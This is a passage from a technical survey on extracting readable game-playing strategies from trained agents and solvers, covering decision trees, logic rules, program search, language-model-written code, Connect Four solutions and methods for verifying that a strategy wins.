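Across 43 games, the outputs that should be easier to understand generally led to weaker play, although the ranking varied from game to game. Logit trees played almost as well as the full teachers. Small trees also helped guide Monte Carlo tree search, a search method based on sampled games. In 30 of the larger games, a search guided by three-level multiclass trees won an average of 67 per cent of its games against an unguided search given the same time. A search guided by the full teachers won 58 per cent, probably because checking hundreds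 of patterns left less time for searching.

Some of the extracted tactics are easy to recognise. For tic-tac-toe, a logit tree with a single test recommends blocking a line of two opposing pieces, and a single-test best-action tree in effect recommends the centre. For Hex, the best-action tree's first pattern prevents the opponent from connecting two nearby pieces. But the logit tree's first pattern recommends against playing in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it reflects weak players in the training games, in which case the rule reproduces those players' errors.

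None of these trees comes with a proof that it wins. In each of 13 small games, every program played each of 63 others 50 times, so the results are win rates against those opponents. The trees also choose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their assessments, so even a tree that ranks the winning move first will sometimes play another one.

The small games have at most 11 playable sites. If each site is empty or holds one of two kinds of piece, there are at most 3^11 = 177,147 arrangements, so checking a strategy against every opponent should be feasible in many of these games. Testing by self-play alone is not enough. In one of the games, Mu Torere, a mistranslated set of rules let the first player win with the opening move. Every training game ended that way, so the program learned no patterns for the second player, who would need them if the first player missed the win.

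### Later work

Later research has mostly tried to produce better trees or verify particular properties. *MoËT* (2019) combines several trees that specialise in different kinds of position. Milani and colleagues judged its improvement over VIPER too small to justify the more complicated strategy. Four of MoËT's five test environments have no opponent, and the fifth is Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, although much smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. A Markov decision process has fixed probabilities for what follows each action, so a tree that is optimal for one is optimal at most against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

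*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) tries to make strategies easier to understand by pruning their trees. Pruning can make a tree easier to check, but it does not establish that the tree wins. *VESPA* (2026) concerns safe reinforcement learning with symbolic strategies that a program can verify. A safety proof shows that a system stays out of forbidden states. It holds against every opponent only if the model of the environment includes every opposing move, and even then staying safe may not be enough to win.

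*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distills networks that control several communicating agents. It fits one CART tree per agent to 100,000 pairs of situations and actions from 1,000 runs. Each tree has about 1,800 tests with 15 levels and about 4,200 with 20 levels. The most common test, 18 per cent of the total, checks the distance to the nearest target.

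The fitting counts every disagreement equally, as DAgger does. The paper measures fidelity on a further 20,000 pairs, but this measurement does not prove anything about play against all opponents. Formal verification of the trees can prove more, but the result holds for the networks only if they choose the same actions as the trees in every situation on which the proof depends.

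## Obtaining the strategy as rules or program code

A decision tree is a poor way to write the strategy for 21 sticks. The tree compares the number of sticks with thresholds, and the correct move alternates between taking one stick and taking two throughout the table, so each of the 14 entries needs its own leaf. A game with more sticks would need a larger tree, but the same one-line remainder rule would still work.

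Rules and programs suit strategies that involve counting, repetition or relations between pieces. In chess, for example, a fork is a move after which one piece attacks two opposing pieces. A knight on any of the 16 central squares attacks eight squares, which form 28 pairs, so a tree that tests individual squares would have to distinguish up to 448 patterns for those squares alone. A single rule with variables for the squares covers them all. Similarly, a loop can express "defend every gate" as one instruction, whereas a language without loops needs one instruction per gate.

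Backeman obtained the remainder rule automatically from his trained agent's table of expected rewards. He gave the solver Z3 a template for a formula with three operators and four inputs. Each operator could be addition, subtraction, multiplication or remainder, and each input could be the number of sticks or a constant from −10 to 10. After several hours, Z3 found (x % 3) − 1, where x is the number of sticks and % gives the remainder. A result of 0 means taking one stick, and 1 means taking two. Another method started with a separate branch for each number of sticks and merged branches with the same move whenever one condition could describe both. Within seconds, this left two branches, one for remainder 1 and one for remainder 2.

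Z3 guarantees only that the formula matches the table for the numbers it was given. The proof by induction shows that the rule wins, including from larger starting numbers.

For larger games, researchers have tried three main routes to rules or code:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning logic rules | Example moves and a vocabulary for describing positions | Rules that pick out certain moves | At most, agreement with the examples |
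| Searching over programs | A playable version of the game and a small programming language | A program in that language | Nothing beyond the results of the games played |
| Asking a language model | A description of the game, and usually feedback from tests | Ordinary program code | Only what a separate check proves |

### Learning logic rules from examples

Inductive logic programming starts with background knowledge B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples. It looks for a set of rules H such that H and B together imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In chess, an example consists of a position and a move, and B defines terms such as "attacks". With these terms, a move from square F to square T is a fork if four conditions hold:

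1. The move turns the current position into a new position Q.
2. In Q, the piece on T attacks an opposing piece on some square X.
3. In Q, it also attacks an opposing piece on some square Y.
4. X and Y are different squares.

These conditions are easy to read, but they aren't a strategy. They don't specify a move when no fork is available, and they also fit a queen move that attacks two pawns but lets a third pawn capture the queen.

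In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) use the fork to illustrate the rule format, then learn rules in that format from 1,297 positions in beginners' online games, each with the move the beginner made. No short set of rules reproduces all of these moves, so their program looks for rules that imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. It discards rules that never apply or match too few of the training moves.

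They tested the rules on another 100 moves, using two main measures. Coverage is the share of positions in which a rule applies. Divergence measures how far the rule's moves are from the beginner's:

Divergence = (1/|P_A|) Σ Σ σ(a₂|s) d(s, a₁, a₂).

Here P_A is the set of test positions in which the rule applies, a₁ is the beginner's move in position s, and σ(a₂|s) is the probability that the rule chooses move a₂. A chess engine supplies d, the distance between a₁ and a₂. The first sum runs over the positions in P_A and the second over the legal moves a₂.

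Krishnan and colleagues used the engine Stockfish 14 as the judge and found that the learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. This result measures imitation, so a rule that repeats a beginner's blunder gets a good score for it. They do not claim that the rules win games.

Better examples can produce better rules. *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?* (Hocquette and Muggleton, 2019) describes MIGO, a system that learns by playing noughts and crosses and Hexapawn, a small game with pawns. MIGO plays against a perfect opponent, so it can win only if it starts from a won position and each of its moves keeps the position won. Every move it makes in a winning game is therefore a correct example, whereas against a weaker opponent it could play badly and still win because the opponent blundered. Perfect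 play from the usual starting position leads to a draw, which would leave MIGO no way to win, so the games start from random positions after one move by each side.

MIGO learns rules for winning in one, two and three moves in stages, with each rule using the earlier ones. A player can win in one move if some move produces a won board. A player can win in two if some move leaves the opponent unable to win at once and unable to stop the player from winning on the next turn.

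These rules restate Kalmár's procedure to a fixed depth, without reference to lines, corners or pawns, so they apply to other games too. The rules from noughts and crosses helped MIGO learn 4 × 4 Hexapawn faster. But the program must search through moves and replies whenever it applies the rules. The average time for one round of play and learning rose from 0.003 seconds on the 3 × 3 Hexapawn board to 3.9 seconds on the 4 × 4 board.

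Hocquette and Muggleton added up the gaps between the best result each starting position allowed and the result the learner got. MIGO's total was lower than those of three types of reinforcement learning in both games, although one of the three, deep Q-learning, used settings chosen for noughts and crosses.

This doesn't prove the rules correct. MIGO has no negative examples to show that a rule is too broad, and Hocquette and Muggleton acknowledge that the learned strategy overgeneralises. Taken literally, the rule for winning in two moves also accepts a move that leaves the opponent with no legal reply, which their version of Hexapawn counts as a draw. The opponent also always plays the same move in the same position, so the games never test the other replies. In games this small, a program can check every reply. In a large game, the method fails before there are rules to check, because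 it needs a perfect opponent to learn from.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) presents a variant, MIPlain, that learns only how to win at noughts and crosses. Its rules describe board patterns that the best move must satisfy, which is closer to how a person would explain the game.

### Searching for a program through self-play

Program search doesn't need examples of good moves. It needs a small language with commands for the game, conditions and ways to combine them, and it tries out programs in that language by playing them against each other. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, state the goal as

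max min U(s₀, σ₁, σ₂),

where U is the first player's result from the starting position s₀, the maximum is over the first player's programs σ₁, and the minimum is over the opponent's programs σ₂. Both players' programs have to be in the small language. Even an exact solution would therefore guarantee nothing against an opponent whose strategy the language can't express.

In practice, the search only approximates a solution:

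1. Start with one program for each player.
2. Choose which of the opponent's programs to play against.
3. Take the player's latest program and replace a random part of it with another part that the language allows. Keep the change if the new program scores better against the chosen opponents. Repeat until the allotted number of games runs out.
4. Add the best program found to the player's collection, switch sides and return to step 2.

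The choice of opponents in step 2 can decide whether the search makes any progress. Suppose rangers defend a park with two gates, and poachers get in if they attack an undefended one. The rangers start by defending gate 2, so the poachers learn to attack gate 1. The rangers switch to gate 1, the poachers switch to gate 2, and the rangers return to gate 2. If each side trains only against the other's latest program, this can go on forever, even though the rangers would always win by defending both gates.

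Keeping all earlier opponents breaks the cycle, because only a program that defends both gates stops both attacks. But each new candidate then has to play many more games. Moraes and colleagues' algorithm, Local Learner, drops an opponent if every program it beat in the latest search also lost to at least one of the remaining opponents. This may remove an opponent too early if the search has not yet tried a program with the weakness that opponent exploits. Local Learner therefore plays each new program against all earlier opponents and repeats the search if a dropped one wins.

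The main test was MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. Moraes and colleagues ran each method eight times and entered its best program in a simulated tournament on seven maps, counting a draw as half a win. Local Learner's programs scored 72 per cent on average, the highest of the eight entrants. They scored 76 per cent against CoAC and 66 per cent against Mayari, the human-written programs that had won the two latest competitions, so they are strong but far from unbeatable.

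The random changes in step 3 waste many games, since most changes make a program worse or don't affect its behaviour. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply better parts. The model writes several complete programs in the small language before the search begins. These are rarely good strategies, but InnateCoder splits them into pieces and keeps one piece for each distinct behaviour. The search draws on these pieces 60 per cent of the time and on random code otherwise, so it can still reach every program in the language. In MicroRTS, where Local Learner chooses the opponents, InnateCoder needed fewer games to find good programs than versions without the model's pieces.

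Program search is also useful when nobody needs a proof. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses it to produce game-character behaviours that designers can read and edit. One example fits on a single line, not counting the functions the game provides.

### A Connect Four program with partial proofs

Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of neural networks. If the model writes ordinary code instead, people can read the strategy and change individual parts. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) used GPT-4 and later Claude to write a Connect Four program this way.

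Berzack and Katz divided the program into scenarios, small independent pieces of code that each handle one rule or tactic. At every turn, a scenario can request certain moves, block others or wait. The program chooses a move that some scenario requests and none blocks. They asked the model for one scenario at a time, because it produced confused code when they asked for several together. They began with the game's rules and then added tactics, including some from published work such as Allis's on Connect Four.

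After each batch of tactics, Berzack and Katz ran a verifier, a program that searches for lines of play in which the opponent wins. They gave the losing line to the language model, asked what had gone wrong and had it write a repair. In one line, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with an empty space at each end, so the program could block only one of the two threats. The model did not recognise the problem until they explained it. It then wrote a scenario to prevent such forks. They could also turn a losing line into a permanent test by adding a scenario that forces the same moves.

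Berzack and Katz's finished program moved first and won every game against three opponents that use minimax search, which looks ahead through both players' moves. It played ten games against one opponent that varies its moves slightly. The program and the other two opponents always play the same way, so a rematch would repeat the first game. The perfect score therefore covers at most 12 different games, all starting from a position that Allis had proved to be a win for the first player.

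The proofs are stronger evidence, but they cover only part of the game. The verifier could not handle all of Connect Four, so Berzack and Katz fixed both players' opening moves in six ways. From each of the six positions, the verifier proved that the program wins whatever the opponent does next. An opponent can avoid these positions by playing differently in the opening. If an opening includes four opposing moves, for instance, the opponent can choose from up to 7^4 = 2,401 openings against this program. Berzack and Katz say the program may still lose. A more capable language model might write better tactics, but proving that they always win would still require a verifier that can cover the whole game.

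### Model-written programs in 2026

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in the self-play loop itself. It replaces the random changes with a model that reads the opponents' code, or a summary of it, and writes a Python program to beat them. Hennes and colleagues tested this on poker and on rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 rounds per match. Players in these games have to act without knowing the opponent's cards or current move, so a predictable strategy can lose heavily. The standard measure of this weakness is exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to the opponent that beats it by the most. Hennes and colleagues estimated it from the worst result against a fixed group of opponents, so the true figure may be higher.

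These are the results in rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs written by people, in points per match:

| Source of the strategies | Average result | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that sees opponents' code and revises its own | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model with evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Language model with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
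| Neural networks trained in the same loop | −108.9 | 423.2 |

A good average can be misleading. In the third row, the language model had no information about its opponents, and its strategies had the second-best average in the table but the worst loss.

In a small version of poker, the programs from evolutionary search lost only 4.4 points per match to a nearly perfect strategy. They won more than that strategy did against an opponent that always calls (110.3 points versus 62.1), but less against one that folds whenever it can (42.0 versus 57.4). Hennes and colleagues tested the programs against only these three opponents, so the results are limited evidence of how much the programs could lose to a worst-case opponent.

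In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write C++ code for search methods that could be used in any game, and for game-specific advice on which moves to try and how to evaluate positions. They compared the search methods with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, giving every method the same advice. On 19 games not used in development, the new methods ranked above the standard version, PUCT, in 62 per cent of games. When trained neural networks supplied the advice instead, the new methods and PUCT performed about equally well.

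Specialised engines at medium and high settings won nearly every game against the model-written programs. Against the engines' lowest settings, the programs scored 32 to 41 per cent in Othello, at most 10 per cent in 9 × 9 Go and at most 7 per cent in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that a better search method can't make up for poor evaluation of positions. The programs' code is readable, but they choose moves by searching, so a person can't tell which move a program will play just by reading its code.

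### What reading the code can't establish

A program can be wrong even when each of its parts makes sense on its own. One of Berzack and Katz's scenarios blocked moves that would let the opponent create a fork later, even ones that won the game immediately by completing four in a row. Under the original rules for combining scenarios, a block always overrode a request, so the program would have missed the win. Berzack and Katz fixed this by giving requests and blocks priorities, with winning moves near the top.

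Some of the code that Li and colleagues' system produced for card and dice games estimates the opponent's hidden information from earlier moves. In a small poker game, adding this code made the strategy easier to beat, raising its exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21, because an opponent can play deceptively to make the estimates wrong.

A program's length can also make its behavior hard to predict. The best rock-paper-scissors program that Hennes and colleagues found has detailed comments, but it combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score. A person can understand every method and still need to run the program to find out what it will do next.

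Whether the code explains a trained agent depends on where it came from. Backeman fitted his formula to a trained agent's table, so it describes the agent's choices. Logic rules can do the same if the examples are the agent's moves. *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* (2022) considers program search with recorded moves from another player. Local Learner and Berzack and Katz's language model had no trained agent to imitate, so they produced new strategies that may be useful but do not show how a neural network plays the same game. Even if such a program and a network agree in every test position, the network may calculate its moves differently and may disagree with the program in other positions.

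## Making a winning strategy small enough to read

Strategies that come with a proof are usually too large to read. The stored proof for checkers, for example, has about 10^7 positions. Anyone who wants to understand such a strategy has to make it smaller without losing the guarantee that it wins.

The easiest way to shrink a strategy is to drop every position that can't arise while the winner follows it. In Connect Four, a first player who always opens in the centre column needs no entries for positions that follow other openings. This also makes it easier to find a simpler rule, because the rule can choose any move in the dropped positions.

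When a position has several winning moves, the choice between them affects the size of the strategy. Suppose moves *a* and *b* both win in one position, but only *b* wins in another. A solver that saves the first winning move it finds may record *a* for the first position and *b* for the second, and the strategy then has to distinguish the two. If the solver records *b* for both, one instruction covers them. Where positions can recur, the chosen move must also bring the win closer.

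Merging symmetric positions can make a strategy table smaller. A Connect Four board and its mirror image have the same value, so a program can store one of them and reflect the move when the other arises, which at most halves the table. This works only if reflection preserves all the rules, and in chess it doesn't while castling is still possible.

The largest savings come from replacing the table with tests on features of the position, as the remainder rule does for 21 sticks.

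### Why the fit must be exact

Programs that learn decision trees normally accept some errors. They stop splitting when another test would help too little, and they prune branches that seem to reflect noise in the data. The learner that produces VIPER's trees also accepts some errors to keep them small. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) points out that the examples from a winning strategy contain no noise, and that the tree must instead reproduce all of them.

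The tree wins if it makes the winning strategy's move in every position that strategy can reach. Both start from the same position and make the same move, so each opposing reply leads them to the same next position, and so on to the end of the game. The tree's moves in other positions don't matter. If the tree makes a different move in even one of the reachable positions, this argument no longer holds. That move may still win, but it can lead to positions the original proof didn't cover.

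Brázdil and colleagues' trees take a position and a possible move, both written as bits, and answer yes or no. For each reachable position, the strategy's move is a good example and every other move is a bad one. The learner chooses tests by entropy, which measures how mixed a group of examples is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of good examples. A group with equal numbers of both has entropy 1, and a group with only one kind has entropy 0. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy afterwards, weighted by group size.

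The last exchange in the game of 21 sticks shows how this can fail. As before, u is 1 if the first player takes two sticks, and e is 1 if the second player does. The good examples for (u, e) are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the bad ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Testing either u or e leaves one good and one bad example in each group, so the gain is zero. A standard learner would stop here with half the examples misclassified, or choose a test arbitrarily, which can produce a very large tree.

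Brázdil and colleagues' learner instead looks ahead, considering two levels of tests together when no single test gives any gain. Testing u and then e separates all four examples, so the combined gain is 1. Looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation, but two levels were usually enough. If two levels give no gain either, a quick statistical rule picks the test. The learner continues until no leaf contains both good and bad examples, so the finished tree is exact whichever tests it used.

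### Trees compared with binary decision diagrams

The usual compact form for such strategies is a binary decision diagram (BDD). Like a tree, a BDD tests one bit at a time, but it tests the bits in the same order on every path. Paths can also merge where the rest of the calculation is the same. A BDD's size depends heavily on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete.

A BDD also has to give an output for every combination of bits, including those that never occur. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with four reachable states, where the strategy doesn't depend on the third state bit. Their tree leaves that bit out, but a BDD that accepts exactly the good examples has to test it, because it must reject the same examples with that bit changed, even though those states can't occur.

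They compared the two forms on games from controller synthesis. In one group, a controller schedules the filling and emptying of tanks in a washing system. Another group came from randomly generated specifications. Size is the number of tests, and each BDD is the smallest from 1,000 random orderings:

| Strategy | Games | Tree smaller than BDD | Average tree size as a share of BDD size |
|---|---|---|---|
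| Washing system, controller wins | 394 | 394 | 24% |
| Washing system, environment wins | 12 | 12 | 3% |
| Random specifications | 976 | 925 | 46% |

Other methods of ordering the bits did not noticeably improve the BDDs. Part of the trees' advantage probably comes from being unconstrained in unreachable states. For the random specifications, giving the learner bits that describe each state's structure, instead of an arbitrary state number, made the trees about another 20 per cent smaller on average.

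For two tanks, one of the controller's trees is small enough for a person to read. When the permitted delay before filling changes, only two constants in the tree change, so a reader can work out the strategy for other delays. Where the environment wins, the tree has one test per tank, three to six in total, while the BDDs have 45 to 554.

The method has two limitations as a way to find the smallest winning strategy. It starts from one fixed strategy and counts every other move as bad, even one that also wins, so it can't exploit the choice between *a* and *b* described above. It also needs a complete list of examples. The largest washing system had 43,203 states and the largest list had 3.36 million examples, which are tiny numbers compared with those for most board games.

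A follow-up in 2019 added linear tests, which compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. Such a test can express "x is less than y" directly, which would take many single-variable tests. Each linear test is harder to read, though, so a tree with fewer nodes is not necessarily easier to follow. The tool dtControl now converts controllers stored as tables into decision trees.

### Connect Four as a table

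Connect Four is a good game for comparing these forms because people have solved it in many ways. Two players drop discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (Allis, 1988) calculated that a complete table would take at least four terabytes, and ruled it out.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the value of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. The program stores sets of positions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). It first works forwards to find all positions with each number of discs, then applies Kalmár's procedure backwards to whole sets at a time. The result takes 89.6 gigabytes, or about 0.16 bits per position, while an ordinary table at two bits per position would take 1.1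 terabytes.

Böck made this possible by encoding each position in 50 bits. The obvious encoding uses two bits per square and one for the player to move, 85 in all, and with it the computation ran out of memory. In each column of Böck's encoding, the highest 1 marks the lowest empty square, and the bits below it show whose discs are there. For example, a column with the first player's disc at the bottom and the second player's disc above it becomes, from the bottom up, 1, 0, 1, followed by zeros.

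A program finds a winning move by looking for one that leaves the opponent in a lost position. This takes at most seven lookups of at most 50 tests each. The table does not record how long a win takes, but a player who keeps choosing such moves can't repeat a position, because every move fills a square. Böck added an alpha-beta search to find the fastest win. From the empty board, it confirmed in 9.2 seconds that the first player wins on ply 41 by starting in the centre.

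Böck's position counts match John Tromp's earlier ones, and the values match an earlier partial solution. These are good checks on the table, but nobody can learn much by reading it, because the diagram for just the 27-disc positions has more than 1.1 billion nodes.

Tromp had already found a much smaller form. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995) lists the values of 67,557 positions with eight discs, leaving out those that are already won or in which the next move is forced. Each value is a win, loss or draw, so five values have 3^5 = 243 combinations and fit in one byte, which has 256 possible values. The remaining 13 byte values can encode runs of equal position values. In *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, a discussion started by marvinborner, Tromp reports that the compressed list takes 12 kilobytes and that a program can use it to compute the best move in any position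 within seconds.

This program has to search during play, so the 12 kilobytes contain only part of the strategy. Tromp also showed a program that solves the game from the empty board in 2 minutes 25 seconds on one core of a 2013 processor, with no stored positions. The amount of stored data therefore means little without also counting the computation needed for each move.

### Connect Four as rules with proofs

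Allis wanted a program that plays by rules a person could follow, but he also showed why sensible rules are not enough. In tic-tac-toe, the rules might be to win if possible, otherwise block a win, otherwise take the centre, and otherwise take a corner. An opponent can beat a player who follows them by starting in a corner and, once the player takes the centre, taking the opposite corner. The player then takes a third corner, and the opponent must block in the fourth, which creates two threats at once.

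For Connect Four on a board with six columns and any even number of rows, Allis gives the second player a strategy that never loses:

1. In columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, reply directly above the opponent's disc.
2. The first time the opponent plays in column 3 or 4, reply in the other of these two columns. After that, reply in the same column if there is room, and otherwise in the other middle column.

In the outer columns, the second player gets every square in an even row. In the two middle columns, the second player gets at least one of the two squares in every odd row. The first player never gets four in a column, because the second player's replies interrupt every run. Any horizontal line of four includes both middle columns, so the first player can't complete one in an odd row. In an even row, the line would also need an outer square, and the second player has all the outer squares in that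 row. A diagonal alternates between odd and even rows, so every diagonal of four includes an outer square in an even row, which the second player also has.

Böck counted 69,173,028,785 positions on a board with six rows, but a player who follows these two instructions will not lose. A person can memorise the strategy in a minute and check the proof in a few more. The proof fails with seven columns because a horizontal line no longer has to include both middle columns.

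A winning strategy for the standard Connect Four board can also be written as explicit rules if the goal is reversed, so that whoever connects four loses. Steele and Larremore (2024) give one for the second player in *Misere Connect Four is Solved*.

On the standard board with the usual goal, Allis's analysis depends on who will run out of safe moves. A threat is an empty square that would complete a line of four. If every column but one is full and the last is empty, the first player is to move, so the first player gets the odd rows in that column and the second player gets the even ones. An odd threat therefore suits the first player and an even threat suits the second. When each player has one threat, in different columns, and no others can arise, the results are as follows:

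| First player's threat | Second player's threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odd row | Even row | First player wins |
| Even row | Even row | Second player wins |
| Even row | Odd row | Draw |
| Odd row | Odd row | Draw |

Suppose the first player has a threat in row 3 of a column where only row 1 is full. Suppose also that every other column has an even number of empty squares and the second player is to move. The first player can answer every move in the same column. Eventually the second player has to play in row 2 of the threatened column, and the first player wins by playing in row 3.

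The table is reliable only if no other threats can arise. Allis gives a position in which both players have odd threats, so the table predicts a draw. But filling one of the columns gives the second player a disc that creates another threat, and the second player wins.

Allis's program, VICTOR, combines nine rules of this type, each with an informal proof. It draws a conclusion only if the rules together deal with every threat. The rules solved all smaller boards but not the standard one, so Allis added a search. The final program uses a database of about half a million positions and always wins when it moves first. Böck's independent computation confirms that the first player can win, but it does not check VICTOR's individual moves.

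### A Connect Four strategy without search

WeakC4, a project by a programmer known as 2swap, needs no search during play. daily.dev's *WeakC4, or Distilling an Emergent Object* describes a small tree that covers the opening and a "steady state diagram" at the end of each branch that covers the rest of the play. The diagrams extend Allis's rule of replying directly above the opponent and use priorities to choose between instructions. This can work because one simple instruction is sometimes enough for every remaining line of play, as with the odd threat in row 3.

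Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, an AI-generated summary, gives the size as about 150 kilobytes and the time per move as proportional to the number of squares on the board. Tromp considers the method close to Allis's but credits 2swap with more general rules and with choosing winning moves that keep the tree small.

| Form | Covers | Stored data | Work for each move |
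|---|---|---|---|
| Böck's table | Every position | 89.6 GB | At most seven lookups |
| Tromp's values | Every position | 12 KB | Search, within seconds |
| Allis's VICTOR | First player's win | About 500,000 positions, plus nine rules | Applying the rules in real time |
| WeakC4 | First player's win | About 150 KB, as reported | One pass over the board |

The evidence for WeakC4 is weaker than for the other three because neither summary describes a separate program that has checked the tree and diagrams against every reply. Such a check should examine the compressed strategy, since compression may introduce errors. *tetrisolve*, a program for completing a line in Tetris against an adversary, finds a strategy by brute force, compresses it into a graph, and then runs another program to verify the graph.

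### Does small mean understandable?

Tromp's 12-kilobyte data set is the smallest in the comparison and probably the least instructive to read. WeakC4 takes more than ten times as much space, but its parts have a meaning on the board. It is still hard to learn. It comes with flash cards for memorising the opening, and one reader in marvinborner's discussion wished for more intuition about how to win, though that is one person's reaction and not a test of how well people learn to play.

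Counting tests can also mislead. Brázdil and colleagues offer an option that joins several tests with "or" and counts them as one. This shrinks all 12 trees for the environment in the washing system to a single node, whether there are three tanks or six. The repeated pattern becomes easier to see, but a reader still has to check the same conditions.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, which introduced the rule learner MIPlain, tested people using simple two-player games. Machine-produced rules helped participants do significantly better than people who learned alone, but only when the rules stayed within limits on their complexity and on the mental effort of applying them. Participants whose rules exceeded these limits did significantly worse than people who learned alone. The experiment did not involve Connect Four, but it gives good reason to doubt that size alone predicts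 how well people will understand a strategy.

Extending to new cases is a more useful sign that a strategy has captured something general. The two instructions for six columns work for any even number of rows. With VICTOR's help, Allis also found rules that guarantee the second player at least a draw on every board with seven columns and an even number of rows, if the first player does not open in the centre. Böck's table has far more information about the standard board, but no moves for a board with eight rows.

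## Checking the strategy with an independent program

Extracting, fitting or compressing a strategy can introduce errors that were not in its source. A checker takes the finished strategy and the rules of the game and checks whether the strategy wins, without relying on the program that produced it. It can be much simpler than a solver because it doesn't have to find good moves. It uses the strategy's move on each of the player's turns and considers alternatives only for the opponent.

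| Method | When to use it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Following every reply | The positions that can arise fit in memory | A definite answer for one game, and a line of play that fails if the answer is no |
| Proving an invariant | There are too many positions to list, but formulas can express the rules and the strategy | A proof that also explains why the strategy wins |
| Checking inside a proof assistant | Other people have to rely on the result, or it must cover infinitely many board sizes | A theorem with a short list of assumptions |

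### Following every reply

The checker stores each position in which the strategy's player is to move, so it examines a repeated position only once:

1. List every position in which the player might have to make a first move.
2. Take an unexamined position P from the list and ask the strategy for its move. If there is no move, or the move is illegal, report failure.
3. Make the move. If it wins, mark P as won and return to step 2. If the game ends in any other way, report failure.
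4. Use the rules to find every legal reply. If a reply ends the game without a win for the player, report failure. If the game continues, record the new position as a successor of P and add it to the list unless it is already there. Return to step 2 while unexamined positions remain.
5. Mark as won every examined position whose successors all have the mark. Repeat until nothing changes.
6. If every position on the list has the mark, the strategy wins. Otherwise, the opponent can stay among the unmarked positions forever.

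Steps 5 and 6 test that play always ends. They are unnecessary for Connect Four, because every move fills a square. In the six-position game used earlier to explain planning, a controller that always moves from A to X can go back and forth between A and X forever. It passes the first four steps, since every move is legal and no reply beats the controller. But under this controller A is its own successor, so it never gets the mark.

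Step 3 must also detect when a game ends because the opponent has no legal move. Otherwise a checker could accept a stalemate as a win, since "every reply leads to a win" is trivially true when there are no replies. If the strategy depends on earlier moves, the checker must treat its memory as part of the position. If the strategy allows several moves in a position, the checker has to follow all of them.

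In *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), Janičić, Marić and Maliković checked a strategy for the chess endgame of king and rook against king. The strategy gives White seven rules in order of priority. The first two are to mate at once if possible, and otherwise to prepare a mate for the next move. The third, which applies in two thirds of the positions, is to use the rook to shrink the rectangle that confines the black king.

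Their checker starts from all 175,168 legal positions with White to move. It first marks those where the strategy mates immediately, then repeatedly adds positions where every Black reply to the strategy's move leads to a marked one. The first runs exposed bugs in their implementation of the strategy. Once these were fixed, the checker confirmed that White always mates within 33 moves. The core of the program is about a hundred lines long and took half a day to write. The C version runs in about five seconds.

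### Proving an invariant with a constraint solver

An exhaustive check shows that a strategy works but not why, and it is impossible for games with too many positions. The alternative is to find an inductive invariant I, a property of positions in which the player is to move, and a progress measure m, a whole number that is never negative. The strategy wins if two conditions hold:

- I is true whenever the player makes a first move.
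- In any position p where I is true, the strategy has a legal move that either wins or leaves the opponent at least one reply. After any reply, either the player has won or the new position q satisfies I and m(q) < m(p).

The measure can't fall forever, so the game must end, and the conditions allow it to end only in a win. Each condition concerns at most one exchange of moves, so a constraint solver can search for a position and a reply that violate it, as Z3 did for Toy Pong. If the solver proves that none exist, the strategy wins.

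A violation can occur even when the strategy is correct. Suppose that the second player in the game of 21 sticks divides the number of sticks left by three and takes the remainder, or takes one stick if the remainder is zero. If I is "at least one stick is left", the solver can return the position with three sticks, where the strategy takes one and the opponent takes the last two. But a second player who follows the strategy never faces three sticks. Strengthening the invariant to "the number of sticks is not a multiple of three" removes the violation without changing the strategy.

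Janičić and colleagues proved the rook endgame this way too. They measure progress by the room, which is half the perimeter of the black king's rectangle, and by the white king's distance from a critical square next to the rook. Their main lemmas are:

1. Black can never capture the rook after a move by the strategy.
2. The two rules that reposition the rook apply only in White's first three moves.
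3. While the room is greater than 3, three exchanges without a mating or repositioning move either reduce the room or leave it unchanged and bring the white king closer to the critical square.
4. Once the room is 3 or less, White must either mate or prepare mate after at most three such exchanges.

The room can't shrink forever, and the white king can't keep getting closer while the room stays the same, so White eventually mates. A solver confirmed for each lemma that no sequence of moves violates it. Combining the lemmas requires induction, which these solvers can't express, so Janičić and colleagues did that step in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their final theorem covers the endgame on every n × n board with n greater than 3.

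### Checking inside a proof assistant

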